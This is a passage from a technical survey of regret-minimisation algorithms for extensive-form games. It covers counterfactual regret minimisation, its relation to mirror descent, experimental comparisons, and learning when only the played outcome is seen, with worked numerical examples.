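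Ha's *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) improves this to $\sqrt n\,\log K\log T$ with a step size that stays fixed during play. Optimistic Hedge is another name for optimistic multiplicative weights. The kernelised method produces the same plans as Optimistic Hedge over reduced pure plans, so the bound also holds for sequential games, with $|\mathcal V|$ in place of *K*. The table lists the resulting guarantees without constants. In the table, $|\mathcal V|$ is the largest number of reduced pure plans of any player.

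| Game and learner | Distance from equilibrium after *T* rounds |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum, ordinary mirror descent | $\sqrt{\log\lvert\mathcal V\rvert/T}$ |
| Two-player zero-sum, optimistic learner | $\log\lvert\mathcal V\rvert/T$ |
| *n* players, kernelised method, 2022 analysis | $n\log\lvert\mathcal V\rvert\log^4T/T$ |
| *n* players, clairvoyant mirror descent, 2024 | $n\log\lvert\mathcal V\rvert\log T/T$ |
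| *n* players, kernelised method, 2026 analysis | $\sqrt n\,\log\lvert\mathcal V\rvert\log T/T$ |

In Fan and colleagues' version of clairvoyant mirror descent, the players revise tentative plans against one another before settling on the plans for a round. With a step size of 1/(2*n*), each revision halves the bound on the prediction error, so a logarithmic number of revisions is enough. The table counts every revision as a round.

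Two results from September 2026 remove the factor log *T* for games given as lists of options. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) modifies regret matching, which favours options that would have done better than the player's actual play. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's regret is at most $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln K)$ for every *T*. A safeguard on the step size keeps regret of order $\sqrt T$ against arbitrary opponents and never takes effect in self-play. Treating every reduced pure plan as an option would give a sequential game the same guarantee with $K=|\mathcal V|$, but each update would take time proportional to *K*, so a practical version would need a shortcut like the kernel.

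Optimistic Hedge already has such a shortcut, and Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves that the algorithm's regret in self-play also stays bounded if the step size is small enough. The bound and the required step size both depend on the numbers of players and options, but the proof gives no formula for either. For a sequential game the number of options is $|\mathcal V|$, which can be exponentially large, so we cannot yet use the theorem to calculate how many rounds a solver would need.

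## Counterfactual regret minimisation as a solution of the same linear problem

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) solves the online linear problem with a separate learner at each information set, which chooses a probability distribution over the moves at that set only. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced the method in 2007, and Kroer notes that all the recent milestones in which programs beat human poker players used equilibria computed by CFR-based algorithms. Like mirror descent, CFR produces a realisation plan $x^t$ in each round and then receives the payoff vector $g^t$.

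### Local payoffs and counterfactual regret

A learner at one information set needs to know what each of its moves is worth. CFR computes this from the bottom of the tree, using player 1's current move probabilities $X_m$:

$$q_m=g_m+\sum_{J:\ \mathrm{par}(J)=m}v(J),\qquad v(I)=\sum_{m\text{ at }I}X_m\,q_m .$$

We call $q_m$ the local payoff of move *m*, and $v(I)$ the counterfactual value of *I*. We compute both as in the best-reply pass, but take an average instead of the maximum. The value $v(I)$ is counterfactual because we compute it as if player 1 had played to reach *I*, whatever weight the plan gives *I*.

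The local regret of a move in one round is $r_m=q_m-v(I)$, the gain from switching to *m* at *I* alone. For the worked plan and the payoff vector from the earlier sections, the pass gives these numbers:

| Information set | Move | Probability | Local payoff | Value of the set | Local regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {U, V} | U | 0.4 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| {U, V} | V | 0.6 | 2 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| {L, R} | L | 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
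| {L, R} | R | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| {C, D} | C | 0.3 | 12.5 | 11.275 | 1.225 |
| {C, D} | D | 0.7 | 10.75 | 11.275 | −0.525 |

R is worth 3.6 here because the calculation assumes that player 1 keeps mixing U and V as before. The best reply would earn 6 after R, but the gain from always playing U is counted at {U, V}.

Over *T* rounds, the counterfactual regret at *I* is the largest total that any single move accumulates there:

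$$R_I^T=\max_{m\text{ at }I}\sum_{t=1}^T r_m^t .$$

### The decomposition

The local regrets add up to the regret of the whole plan because they form one of the equivalent payoff vectors described earlier. Let *v* contain the counterfactual values, with $v_\varnothing=\langle g,x\rangle$. Comparing coordinates shows that $r=g-E^\top v$, where $r_\varnothing=0$. For any plan *x*′, the earlier formula for such vectors then gives

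$$\langle r,x'\rangle=\langle g,x'\rangle-v_\varnothing=\langle g,x'\rangle-\langle g,x\rangle .$$

CFR therefore only rewrites the linear problem. *Equivalence Analysis between Counterfactual Regret Minimization and Online Mirror Descent* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) states the same identity in terms of losses.

To get the regret bound, write each weight of the comparator *x*′ as its parent's weight times a move probability $X'_m$, and add up the rounds:

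$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle g^t,x'-x^t\rangle=\sum_I x'_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\sum_{m\text{ at }I}X'_m\sum_{t=1}^T r_m^t\ \le\ \sum_I x'_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\,R_I^T .$$

The inequality holds because an average over moves cannot exceed the largest term. If *x*′ is the best fixed plan, player 1's total regret is at most the sum of the local regrets weighted by *x*′. These weights are at most 1, so the total regret is also at most the sum of the positive local regrets. The combined learner is therefore no-regret if every local learner is.

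In the example, the best reply is (R, U, C), which gives every information set a parent weight of 1. The local regrets 0.8, 2.4 and 1.225 sum to 4.425, which equals 19 − 14.575. If the comparator is (L, D) instead, it never reaches {U, V}, so that set contributes nothing to the sum. The sum is then −0.8 − 0.525 = −1.325, which equals the plan's payoff of 13.25 minus 14.575.

The example also shows that the bound needs a sum, since the total regret exceeds the largest local regret, which is 2.4. *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* instead describes the total regret as bounded by the largest local regret.

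The weighted sum can exceed the true regret. In the four rounds from the first section, player 1 chose L in round one. Suppose that player 1 would have played U after R in that round. The total local regrets are then 10 for L, 5 for R, 25 for U, 5 for V, −10 for C and 10 for D. The local regrets for the best fixed plan, (R, U, D), sum to 5 + 25 + 10 = 40, the regret found earlier. The bound is 10 + 25 + 10 = 45, because it uses the largest regret at {L, R}, which is 10 for L, while the best plan plays R, which has a regret of 5.

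### The algorithm with regret matching

One round of CFR has four steps:

1. Each local learner supplies a distribution over its moves.
2. A top-down pass multiplies these probabilities into the plan $x^t$.
3. After the round, a bottom-up pass turns $g^t$ into local payoffs.
4. Each local learner receives the local payoffs of its own moves and updates its records.

As with dilated entropy, a round takes time proportional to the number of sequences and needs no projection. Farina leaves the choice of local learner open in his pseudocode, since any no-regret learner for the simplex works.

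The usual choice is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. It keeps a running total $Q_m$ of each move's local regret and plays the moves with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it can play any distribution, such as the uniform one. A variant called regret matching⁺ resets negative totals to zero after every round.

Suppose player 1 used the worked plan in the first round. Only R, U and C have positive regret totals, so the next plan is (R, U, C), the best reply to what player 1 saw in that round. In the second round, player 2 opens with b, and D would have earned 10 more than C. Under regret matching, the totals become 1.225 for C and 9.475 for D, so D gets probability 0.886. Regret matching⁺ reset D's earlier total of −0.525 to zero, so it gives D probability 0.891. The totals at {L, R} and {U, V} do not change.

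The difference between the two rules grows when a move has done badly for a long time. If D's total had been −100, regret matching would need more than ten such rounds before playing D, while regret matching⁺ would play it in the next round.

CFR⁺ replaces the regret matching in CFR with regret matching⁺. It also updates the players in turn, so that the second responds to the first player's new plan, and weights round *t* in proportion to *t* in the final average.

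### What the decomposition guarantees

Regret matching has a short regret proof. At any information set, the average local regret under the current probabilities, $\sum_m X_m r_m$, is zero. Since the probabilities are proportional to the positive totals, the vector of local regrets is perpendicular to the vector $Q^+$ of positive totals. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $Q^+$ grows by at most $\|r_I^t\|^2$ in round *t*. Hence

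$$R_I^T\le\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\|r_I^t\|^2},$$

and the same argument covers regret matching⁺.

At an information set with two moves, $\|r_I^t\|$ is at most the difference between their local payoffs. In the running example this difference never exceeds 15 at {L, R}, 25 at {U, V} and 35 at {C, D}, so total regret is at most $75\sqrt T$. Player 2's probability of opening with a and that of opening with b or c sum to at most 1, which lowers the bound to $\sqrt{40^2+35^2}\,\sqrt T\approx53\sqrt T$, close to the $52\sqrt T$ for mirror descent with weight-one dilated entropy.

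In deep trees the comparison is much less favourable to CFR, because the local bounds add up along a path. In the earlier chain of 1,023 decisions between stopping and continuing, with payoffs between −1 and 1, each local regret is at most $2\sqrt T$, so the decomposition guarantees only a total regret of at most $2{,}046\sqrt T$. The bound for mirror descent is $3.7\sqrt T$. CFR's actual regret may be much smaller than the bound from its standard proof.

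### Is CFR a form of mirror descent?

Like counterfactual regret minimisation, mirror descent with a dilated regulariser splits into local learners, but the two methods differ in the number that an information set passes up to its parent sequence. The table shows this number for {U, V}, starting from the worked plan with a step size of 0.1 and entropy penalties.

| Method | Value passed up to R |
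|---|---|
| Best reply | 6 |
| Mirror descent with weight-one dilated entropy | 3.796 |
| CFR | 3.6 |

CFR passes the value earned by the current probabilities up the tree, whereas mirror descent passes up the value of the regularised problem, which already accounts for the improvement player 1 is about to make at {U, V}. With multiplicative weights as the local learner, CFR would raise the probability of R from 0.5 to 0.540, while mirror descent would raise it to 0.545. The difference vanishes as the step size shrinks, but the two algorithms are distinct at any fixed step size.

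Researchers have established exact links for regret matching. Liu and colleagues credit Waugh and Bagnell with showing that regret matching is equivalent to dual averaging, a form of follow-the-regularised-leader. To see why, consider an information set with no others below it, and let *G* contain the total payoffs of its moves. With the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|b\|^2$, the regularised leader plays

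$$b_m=\frac{\max(G_m-\alpha,\,0)}{\beta},$$

where α is the one number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Regret matching uses the same formula, with the total payoff *V* that the learner has earned in place of α, and the sum of the positive regrets in place of β. If we set β to that sum, then α must equal *V*, and the two rules coincide.

As Liu and colleagues point out, this argument applies only at the bottom of the tree. Further up, the regularised leader receives a value of $\alpha+\tfrac\beta2\|b\|^2$ from below, whereas CFR receives $\alpha$. After the first round of the example, {U, V} has $\alpha = 3.6$ and $\beta = 2.4$, and its next distribution puts all its weight on U, so $\|b\|^2 = 1$. The regularised leader therefore sends 4.8 up the tree, whereas CFR sends 3.6.

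To correct this, Liu and colleagues add $\tfrac\beta2\|b^{t+1}\|^2$ to the local penalty, where $b^{t+1}$ is the distribution the learner is about to play. This term is constant within the information set, so it does not affect the choice there, but it is multiplied by the parent weight and so removes exactly the surplus of 1.2. Working upwards, they prove that CFR produces the same plans as follow-the-regularised-leader with this penalty when it uses regret matching, and as a version of mirror descent when it uses regret matching⁺. They assume that every information set has at least one positive regret total, which a program can ensure with small positive starting values.

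The two algorithms produce the same plans in every round, but this equivalence has limited practical use. The penalty changes from round to round and its coefficients are CFR's regret totals, so running the equivalent algorithm would require running CFR alongside it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not improve the known guarantees for CFR.

Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) describe a looser connection in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, which they present as intuition rather than a theorem. They interpret regret matching⁺ as projected gradient ascent on each simplex, with a step size of one over the sum of the totals. The match is approximate because the sum changes between rounds and resetting negative totals to zero is not quite a projection.

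### Blackwell approachability on the whole polytope

Regret matching⁺ is also an instance of Blackwell approachability, a method for steering the average of a sequence of vectors towards a target set. Here the vectors are the local regrets, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. The learner stores a non-negative multiple of a distribution and rescales it to sum to 1.

*Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* applies the same idea to the whole polytope. Its algorithm, Predictive Treeplex Blackwell⁺, stores a non-negative multiple of an entire plan, as Gordon's Lagrangian Hedging did, and updates it by mirror descent. As with regret matching, the step size does not affect the plans it produces.

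The treeplex method resembles CFR but is not equivalent to it, as running the version without predictions on the two rounds used above shows. After the first round, it stores about 1.1 times the plan (R, U, C), so it agrees with regret matching. In the second, player 2 opens with b, which gives no information about {L, R} or {U, V}. CFR leaves its choices there unchanged, but the treeplex method moves to a plan with weights 0.45 on L, 0.40 on RU, 0.15 on RV and 1 on D.

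This happens because one scale applies to the whole plan. The large regret at {C, D} raises that scale from 1.1 to 4.5, so the earlier evidence for R and U now has little effect. In CFR, each information set has its own scale.

### Experiments up to 2024

Farina and colleagues compared CFR and CFR⁺ with optimistic learners that work on the whole polytope of realisation plans, using the dilated squared Euclidean norm as regulariser. They measured the saddle-point gap, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses. They computed it from the latest plans for the optimistic learners and from the weighted average of the plans for CFR⁺.

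In the first test game, each player has two moves, and player 1's payoffs are 5 and −1 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second. Over 20,000 rounds, the gap of CFR⁺ shrank roughly like $T^{-0.74}$, the slowest rate for that algorithm known to the researchers. In this game and in Kuhn's poker, the optimistic learners reached gaps up to twelve orders of magnitude smaller than those of CFR⁺.

The order reversed in a ten-card version of Leduc hold'em, where each player has 390 decision points and 911 sequences. CFR⁺ had the smaller gap, although the optimistic regularised leader had the smaller sum of regrets. Farina and colleagues could not explain why the gap for CFR⁺ was so much smaller than expected from its regret.

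Part of the answer lies in how CFR⁺ departs from the setting of our earlier equation, which made the gap equal to the sum of the average regrets. That equation requires uniform averages and simultaneous updates. If player 2 instead responds to $x^{t+1}$ with $y^t$ still in place, the same algebra gives

$$\text{gap}=\frac{R_1^T+R_2^T}{T}-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T (x^{t+1}-x^t)^\top Ay^t ,$$

where the gap now uses player 1's average from rounds 2 to *T* + 1. The last sum measures how much each of player 1's updates improves on the previous plan against the same opponent. For regret matching⁺ it is never negative, so the gap can be smaller than the regrets alone suggest. The weighting of later rounds changes the gap further, without changing the regrets at all.

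Kroer compares three variants of CFR with the excessive gap technique, a convex optimisation method whose error provably shrinks like 1/*T*. The test games are Leduc hold'em with 6, 30 and 70 cards, and a game in which a defender tries to intercept an attacker on a graph. Over about a thousand passes through the tree, CFR⁺ was much faster despite its weaker guarantee. Kroer adds that ordinary mirror descent and the regularised leader would do much worse than the excessive gap technique.

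In the treeplex experiments, every algorithm used alternating updates and its best averaging scheme, which removed two of the advantages of CFR⁺. The test games were Kuhn's poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. Predictive CFR⁺ counts the latest local regrets a second time as a forecast of the next ones. Its average plans were the best, ahead of those from both the treeplex method and an optimistic mirror descent with a 1/*T* guarantee. No algorithm consistently had the best latest plans.

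### The comparisons of 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly compares local learners with one another. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them inside CFR on one matrix game and five kinds of sequential game, and none was best in all of them. One of the four, an optimistic gradient method whose step size depends on its past prediction errors, performed about as well as the best forms of regret matching.

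*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons. They ran six versions of CFR with alternating updates on 15 games and recorded when each first brought exploitability (half the gap) below $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. At least three algorithms reached the target in 33 combinations of game and target. The table counts how often each algorithm finished first or in the top three, counting ties for every algorithm involved.

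| Version of CFR | First, by time | Top three, by time | First, by rounds | Top three, by rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | 14 | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| One-third prediction | 10 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Full prediction (predictive CFR⁺) | 5 | 21 | 3 | 19 |
| Discounted, with prediction | 3 | 11 | 6 | 19 |
| Discounted | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Increasing-regret prediction | 0 | 9 | 2 | 17 |

The fractions determine how much of the latest local regret the learner adds as a forecast. Discounted versions give old regrets less weight, and the increasing-regret version stops the stored regret vector from getting shorter.

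The results behind these averages differ widely between games. In a pursuit game, full prediction needed 66 times as many rounds as half prediction to reach $10^{-6}$, but in Battleship it needed 0.4 times as many. The discounted version without prediction had the fewest top-three finishes, yet it was the fastest on the subgames of no-limit Texas hold'em. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a learner that works on the whole polytope, so their results do not update the comparison between the two families.

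### Why local learners often win

Self-play does not produce the random payoffs used to prove the worst-case bounds, so CFR can perform better than its guarantee. This does not explain why CFR also outperforms optimistic methods designed for self-play.

The most convincing explanation concerns step sizes. If we multiply all the local payoffs at an information set by the same positive number, the regret totals are multiplied by it too, and regret matching plays as before. If player 2 opened with action a only a hundredth as often as in the example, the payoff coefficients for L, RU and RV would shrink a hundredfold, but regret matching at {L, R} and {U, V} would not change. The regularised leader with dilated entropy and a step size of 0.1 would give U a probability of 0.501 after one round, instead of 0.599. In a large game many information sets are this hard to reach, and no single step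 size works well for all of them.

Several experiments support this account. Splitting the problem into local learners is not enough by itself to match CFR⁺, since the treeplex paper cites earlier work in which CFR with mirror descent at each information set did not do so. But the gradient method of Zhang and colleagues kept up with regret matching once it adapted its step size at each set. Liu and colleagues ran mirror descent on the whole polytope with a separate penalty coefficient for each information set, tuned roughly for each game. In eight test games, it was always faster than ordinary mirror descent and lost to CFR⁺ in only two.

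Adapting step sizes does not always help. The treeplex paper also tested a method that learns a separate step size for every coordinate, and the method performed poorly in some games. This is probably because its step sizes keep shrinking like $1/\sqrt T$, whereas those of regret matching shrink only as regret accumulates.

Alternating updates also speed up counterfactual regret minimisation, for reasons that researchers have not settled. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the speed-up at one to two orders of magnitude. A common explanation is that alternation works like optimism with a perfect forecast, because the second player sees the first player's new strategy. Li and Huang tested this by giving the second player the same information as a temporary forecast, which it used once and then discarded. On a family of games with two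 moves per player, the final gap was 5 to 154 times as large as under true alternation, with a median of 28.7. The benefit seems to depend on adding the new information to the stored regrets.

Zhang and colleagues partly explain these results by proving that CFR with suitable local learners keeps every local regret bounded in self-play, which gives average plans an error of order 1/*T*. Their theorem requires an equilibrium in which each player's own plan can reach all of that player's information sets. The running example has no such equilibrium. If player 2 opened with c, player 1 would get more than the game's value of 5, so in equilibrium player 2 never opens with c and never reaches {s, t}.

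Nguyen and colleagues prove a 1/*T* rate for alternating play with half prediction, but only for games given as a payoff matrix. For zero-sum sequential games in general, the optimistic learners on the whole polytope still have the stronger guarantee.

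## Learning when only the played outcome is seen

Every learner described so far receives the whole payoff vector after each round, but a real player sees far less. Suppose player 2 opens with a and then picks p, while player 1 plays R and then V. Player 1 observes only that they passed through {L, R} and {U, V}, chose R and V, and received 15. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, call this bandit feedback. The player observes their own information sets, moves and payoffs, but not the opponent's moves or the true node in the tree.

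A player who knows the rules may still be unable to work out what unplayed actions would have earned. If player 1 had chosen L, the game would have ended before player 2 picked p or q, so player 1 would not have learned what U or V would have earned.

### An unbiased estimate from one outcome

Because payoffs are linear in the plan, a random vector with the right average can stand in for the payoff vector. Let $\hat g^t$ be an estimate whose expected value, given everything before round *t*, is $g^t$. The learner fixes $x^t$ before the round's random draws, so for any fixed plan *x*

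$$\mathbb E_t\langle \hat g^t,\,x-x^t\rangle=\langle g^t,\,x-x^t\rangle .$$

The learner's expected regret relative to *x* over all rounds is the same whether we compute it from the estimates or the true vectors, so we can give the estimates to any learner on the polytope.

To build an estimate, player 1 divides the payoff by the weight of the sequence just played. If play ends at leaf *z*, then

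$$\hat g_\sigma=\begin{cases}u(z)/x_\sigma & \text{if }\sigma=\sigma_1(z),\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This importance-weighted estimate uses only player 1's own plan and payoff. To prove that it is unbiased, recall that play ends at *z* with probability $c(z)\,p_2(z)\,x_{\sigma_1(z)}$. Hence

$$\mathbb E[\hat g_\sigma]=\sum_{z:\ \sigma_1(z)=\sigma}c(z)\,p_2(z)\,x_\sigma\,\frac{u(z)}{x_\sigma}=g_\sigma .$$

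The weight cancels, provided it is positive. If a sequence has weight zero, player 1 never plays it and its estimate is always zero.

Suppose player 1 used the worked plan in the play above. RV has weight 0.3, so the estimate is 15/0.3 = 50 for RV and 0 for every other sequence. The true RV coordinate is 2 against the player 2 who randomises over all four openings. Player 1 gets the estimate 50 with probability 0.06. With the same probability, player 1 plays RV and player 2 picks q, which gives an estimate of −5/0.3, or about −16.7. In all other plays the RV estimate is 0. The average is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, which matches the true coordinate.

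### Where the variance comes from

Squaring the estimate before averaging leaves one factor of the weight in the denominator:

$$\mathbb E[\hat g_\sigma^2]=\frac1{x_\sigma}\sum_{z:\ \sigma_1(z)=\sigma}c(z)\,p_2(z)\,u(z)^2 .$$

For RV this is 50/0.3, which gives a standard deviation of about 13 around a mean of 2. If the weight of RV were 0.003, the standard deviation would be about 129, and the estimate would nearly always be 0 but occasionally 5,000. Small weights are common in deep games because each weight is a product of move probabilities. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) likewise describes sampling probabilities as depending exponentially on depth.

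One noisy estimate can move the learner's plan far in the wrong direction. Starting from the worked plan, mirror descent with weight-one dilated entropy and a step size of 0.1 would lower the weight of RV from 0.3 to 0.27 with the true vector, but the estimate of 50 raises it to 0.98.

A smaller step size and a change of sign make the noise manageable. Replace each payoff by a loss between 0 and 1, here (50 − payoff)/55, so that an estimate can lower the weight of the sequence just played but never raise it. Mirror descent with weight-one dilated entropy gives the same plans as multiplicative weights over the reduced pure plans. If $\lambda^t(\pi)$ is the probability of pure plan π and $\hat\ell^t$ is the estimated loss vector, the standard bound on estimated regret for non-negative losses is

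$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal V|}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_\pi\lambda^t(\pi)\,\langle\hat\ell^t,\pi\rangle^2 .$$

Only one coordinate of $\hat\ell^t$ can be non-zero, say σ, and the pure plans that use σ have total probability $x_\sigma$. The inner sum is therefore $x_\sigma\hat\ell_\sigma^2$, and the extra factor $x_\sigma$ cancels the one in the denominator above. The expected value of the inner sum is at most *Q*, the largest value that $\sum_z c(z)\,p_2(z)$ can take over the other players' strategies. With the best step size, expected regret relative to any fixed plan is at most

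$$\sqrt{2\,Q\,T\ln|\mathcal V|}.$$

In the running example *Q* is 3, which player 2 achieves by always opening with a. In the original units the bound is about $180\sqrt T$, compared with $52\sqrt T$ for a learner that sees the whole vector.

### Sampling to save computation

Monte Carlo CFR (Lanctot et al., 2009) uses such estimates when the game is known. The program controls both players and could compute the exact payoff vector, but in a very large game even one pass over the tree takes too long. As Farina (2021) explains in *Monte-Carlo CFR and offline optimization techniques*, sparse estimates help because CFR accumulates no regret and has nothing to update in a subtree where every coordinate is zero.

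External sampling draws the moves of chance and player 2 at random but follows all of player 1's moves. If it draws a and then p, the estimate is 5 for L, 10 for RU and 15 for RV. The estimate is unbiased because the payoff vector is linear in player 2's plan, and it involves no division by small weights. Outcome sampling takes less computation per round because it follows a single path, and it uses the importance-weighted estimate.

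A program that samples outcomes can draw player 1's moves from any plan *w* with positive weights instead of the learner's plan $x^t$, as long as it divides by $w_\sigma$ rather than $x^t_\sigma$. In the earlier chain of 1,023 decisions between stopping and continuing, a fair coin at each decision would give the last sequences a weight of $2^{-1023}$. A balanced plan, which picks moves in proportion to the size of the subtrees below them, gives each of the 1,024 final sequences a weight of 1/1,024. Bai and colleagues credit this kind of sampling to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020), which also shows that any regret minimiser can work with any unbiased estimator of the payoff vector, with Monte Carlo CFR as one special case.

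The cost of sampling depends on how large the estimates can get. Let *M* bound the difference in payoff between any two plans under the true vectors, and let $\hat M$ bound it under the estimates. For a fixed plan *x*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R^T(x)\le\hat R^T(x)+(M+\hat M)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\hat R^T(x)$ is the regret measured with the estimates. The gap between the two regrets is a sum of *T* bounded random terms, each with mean zero given the past, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a sum can stray. Farina states the result for the best plan in hindsight, but the proof treats one plan at a time. When opponents adapt, the best plan itself depends on the random draws. Applying the inequality to all reduced pure plans at once covers this case and replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ by $\ln(|\mathcal V|/\delta)$.

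This regret is measured for the plans $x^t$, not the sampling plans *w*. That is enough for computing an equilibrium, which requires only the average of the $x^t$. It does not guarantee low regret for a player who incurs the loss from every sampled play, as Bai and colleagues stress about their own sampled version of CFR.

### When even the path is hidden

In an unknown game, player 1 learns from plays whose payoffs count. *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm, 2021) studies an especially strict version, in which player 1 submits a pure plan and learns only its payoff. After submitting (R, V, C), for example, player 1 would not know whether the payoff came from V or from C, so it could not use importance weighting on the final sequence.

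Their estimate uses the correlations between sequences in the randomly drawn pure plan π. Let $C=\mathbb E[\pi\pi^\top]$, and let $C^-$ be any matrix with $CC^-C=C$. The basic estimate is

$$\hat g=\langle g,\pi\rangle\,C^-\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[\hat g]=C^-Cg .$$

If the drawn plans span the same space as all the pure plans, every realisation plan *x* can be written as $Cv$ for some *v*. Then $\langle\mathbb E[\hat g],x\rangle=v^\top CC^-Cg=v^\top Cg=\langle g,x\rangle$. The estimated payoff of every plan is therefore correct in expectation, even though individual coordinates of $\hat g$ may be biased. Farina and colleagues choose $C^-$ and a correction term so that the estimate can be computed in one pass over the decision tree.

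Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm construct an unbiased estimate of the loss vector from the played outcome. They feed it to mirror descent with dilated entropy and prove that expected regret relative to any fixed plan is of order $\sqrt T$. In experiments against a fixed equilibrium opponent, their method had lower regret than Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin's 2008 method, the only earlier polynomial-time method with a comparable guarantee. It also had lower regret than an online form of Monte Carlo CFR in Kuhn's poker, but not in Goofspiel or Leduc hold'em. The Monte Carlo method used the observed path of play and had no regret guarantee.

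### Expectation and high probability

The guarantee of Farina and colleagues bounds $\max_x\mathbb E[R^T(x)]$, often called pseudo-regret. This can be far smaller than $\mathbb E[\max_x R^T(x)]$ when the opponent adapts. Suppose player 1 mixes evenly between two moves in every round. Both moves yield 0 in the first round. In every later round, the opponent plays so that the move player 1 drew in the first round yields −1 and the other yields 1. Player 1 and each fixed move all earn 0 on average, so pseudo-regret is zero. But in every run one of the two moves would have earned *T* − 1, so $\mathbb E[\max_x R^T(x)]$ is *T* − 1.

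The difference between regret and pseudo-regret matters in self-play, where each opponent adapts as it learns. How far the average plans are from equilibrium depends on the regret relative to the best plan in hindsight, so a bound on pseudo-regret does not guarantee convergence.

Kozuno and colleagues obtained a high-probability bound in 2021 with implicit exploration, which adds a small number γ to the denominator of the estimated loss:

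$$\tilde\ell_\sigma=\frac{\text{observed loss}}{x_\sigma+\gamma}\quad\text{for the sequence played.}$$

A payoff of 15 corresponds to a loss of 0.636. With weight 0.003, the unbiased estimate would be 212, but with γ = 0.05 it is 12, and no estimate can exceed 1/γ = 20. Using γ biases the estimates by understating the losses of rarely played sequences, which leads the learner to try them more often.

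### Bounds in terms of information sets and moves

Let player 1 have *N* information sets with *A* moves at each, and let *H* be the largest number of moves player 1 makes in one play. The regret bound of Kozuno and colleagues is of order $HN\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms. The bound $\sqrt{2QT\ln|\mathcal V|}$ suggests why their bound grows in proportion to *N*. In a game with two moves at each information set, suppose half of the sets follow different opening moves by player 2, and the other half form one large tree of player 1's own decisions. The first half makes $\ln|\mathcal V|$ of order *N* and the second makes *Q* of order *N*, so $\sqrt{2QT\ln|\mathcal V|}$ is of order $N\sqrt T$.

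Bai and colleagues remove a factor of $\sqrt N$ by balancing the regulariser. They divide each information set's entropy term by the weight that a balanced plan gives its moves, and scale γ by the same weights. Their algorithm, Balanced OMD (online mirror descent), has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3NAT}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. It requires the shape of player 1's decision tree in advance, but not the payoffs or chance probabilities.

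Every learner provably has expected regret of order at least $\sqrt{NAT}$ in some game, once *T* ≥ *NA*. The intuition comes from a card game in which chance deals player 1 one of *N* equally likely hands, each with *A* moves whose payoffs are unrelated to those of other hands. Each hand comes up about *T*/*N* times, and learning its best move from the payoffs of the chosen moves alone incurs regret of order $\sqrt{AT/N}$, so the total over *N* hands is of order $\sqrt{NAT}$.

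If the player saw the whole payoff vector, every round would reveal the payoffs for all *N* hands, each scaled by the hand's probability, 1/*N*. Regret would then be at most of order $\sqrt{T\log A}/N$ for each hand and $\sqrt{T\log A}$ in total. In this game hidden payoffs therefore raise regret by a factor of order at least $\sqrt{NA/\log A}$. The gap can also be wide without chance moves. If player 1 makes *H* choices in a row and sees a payoff only at the end, there are $A^H$ pure plans. Full payoff vectors allow regret of order $\sqrt{TH\log A}$, while under bandit feedback regret of order $\sqrt{TA^H}$ is unavoidable.

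Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, settle the remaining dependence on *H*, up to logarithms. Let *n* be player 1's total number of moves, counted over all information sets. They prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{HnT}$ when the number of moves can vary between information sets. In the hard game, player 1 chooses among *K* moves at the start, then makes only forced moves and receives the same reward *H* times. The regret is therefore *H* times the usual bandit regret of $\sqrt{KT}$, which equals $\sqrt{HnT}$ because *n* = *HK*. When every information set has the same number of moves, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{nT}$.

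With high probability, the regret of Balanced FTRL (follow-the-regularised-leader) matches both lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm requires the tree's shape as input. Adaptive FTRL does not require this input. It estimates from past plays how often the other players and chance let player 1 reach each information set, and its regret is of order $H\sqrt{nT}$.

These differences had little effect in experiments. Fiegel and colleagues compared their algorithms with those of Kozuno and Bai on Kuhn's poker, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice. After they tuned the step sizes for each game, all the algorithms performed similarly, though Adaptive FTRL did slightly worse.

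High-probability guarantees also exist for players who see only the total payoff. In *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) translate a player's decisions into a path through a network. Their estimates are correct only for differences between paths, but regret depends only on those differences. For a decision tree with *Z* end points, they obtain regret of order $\sqrt{ZT\log|\mathcal V|}$ against adaptive opponents, with polynomial-time updates. The best earlier bound for an efficient method was of order $Z^2\sqrt T$.

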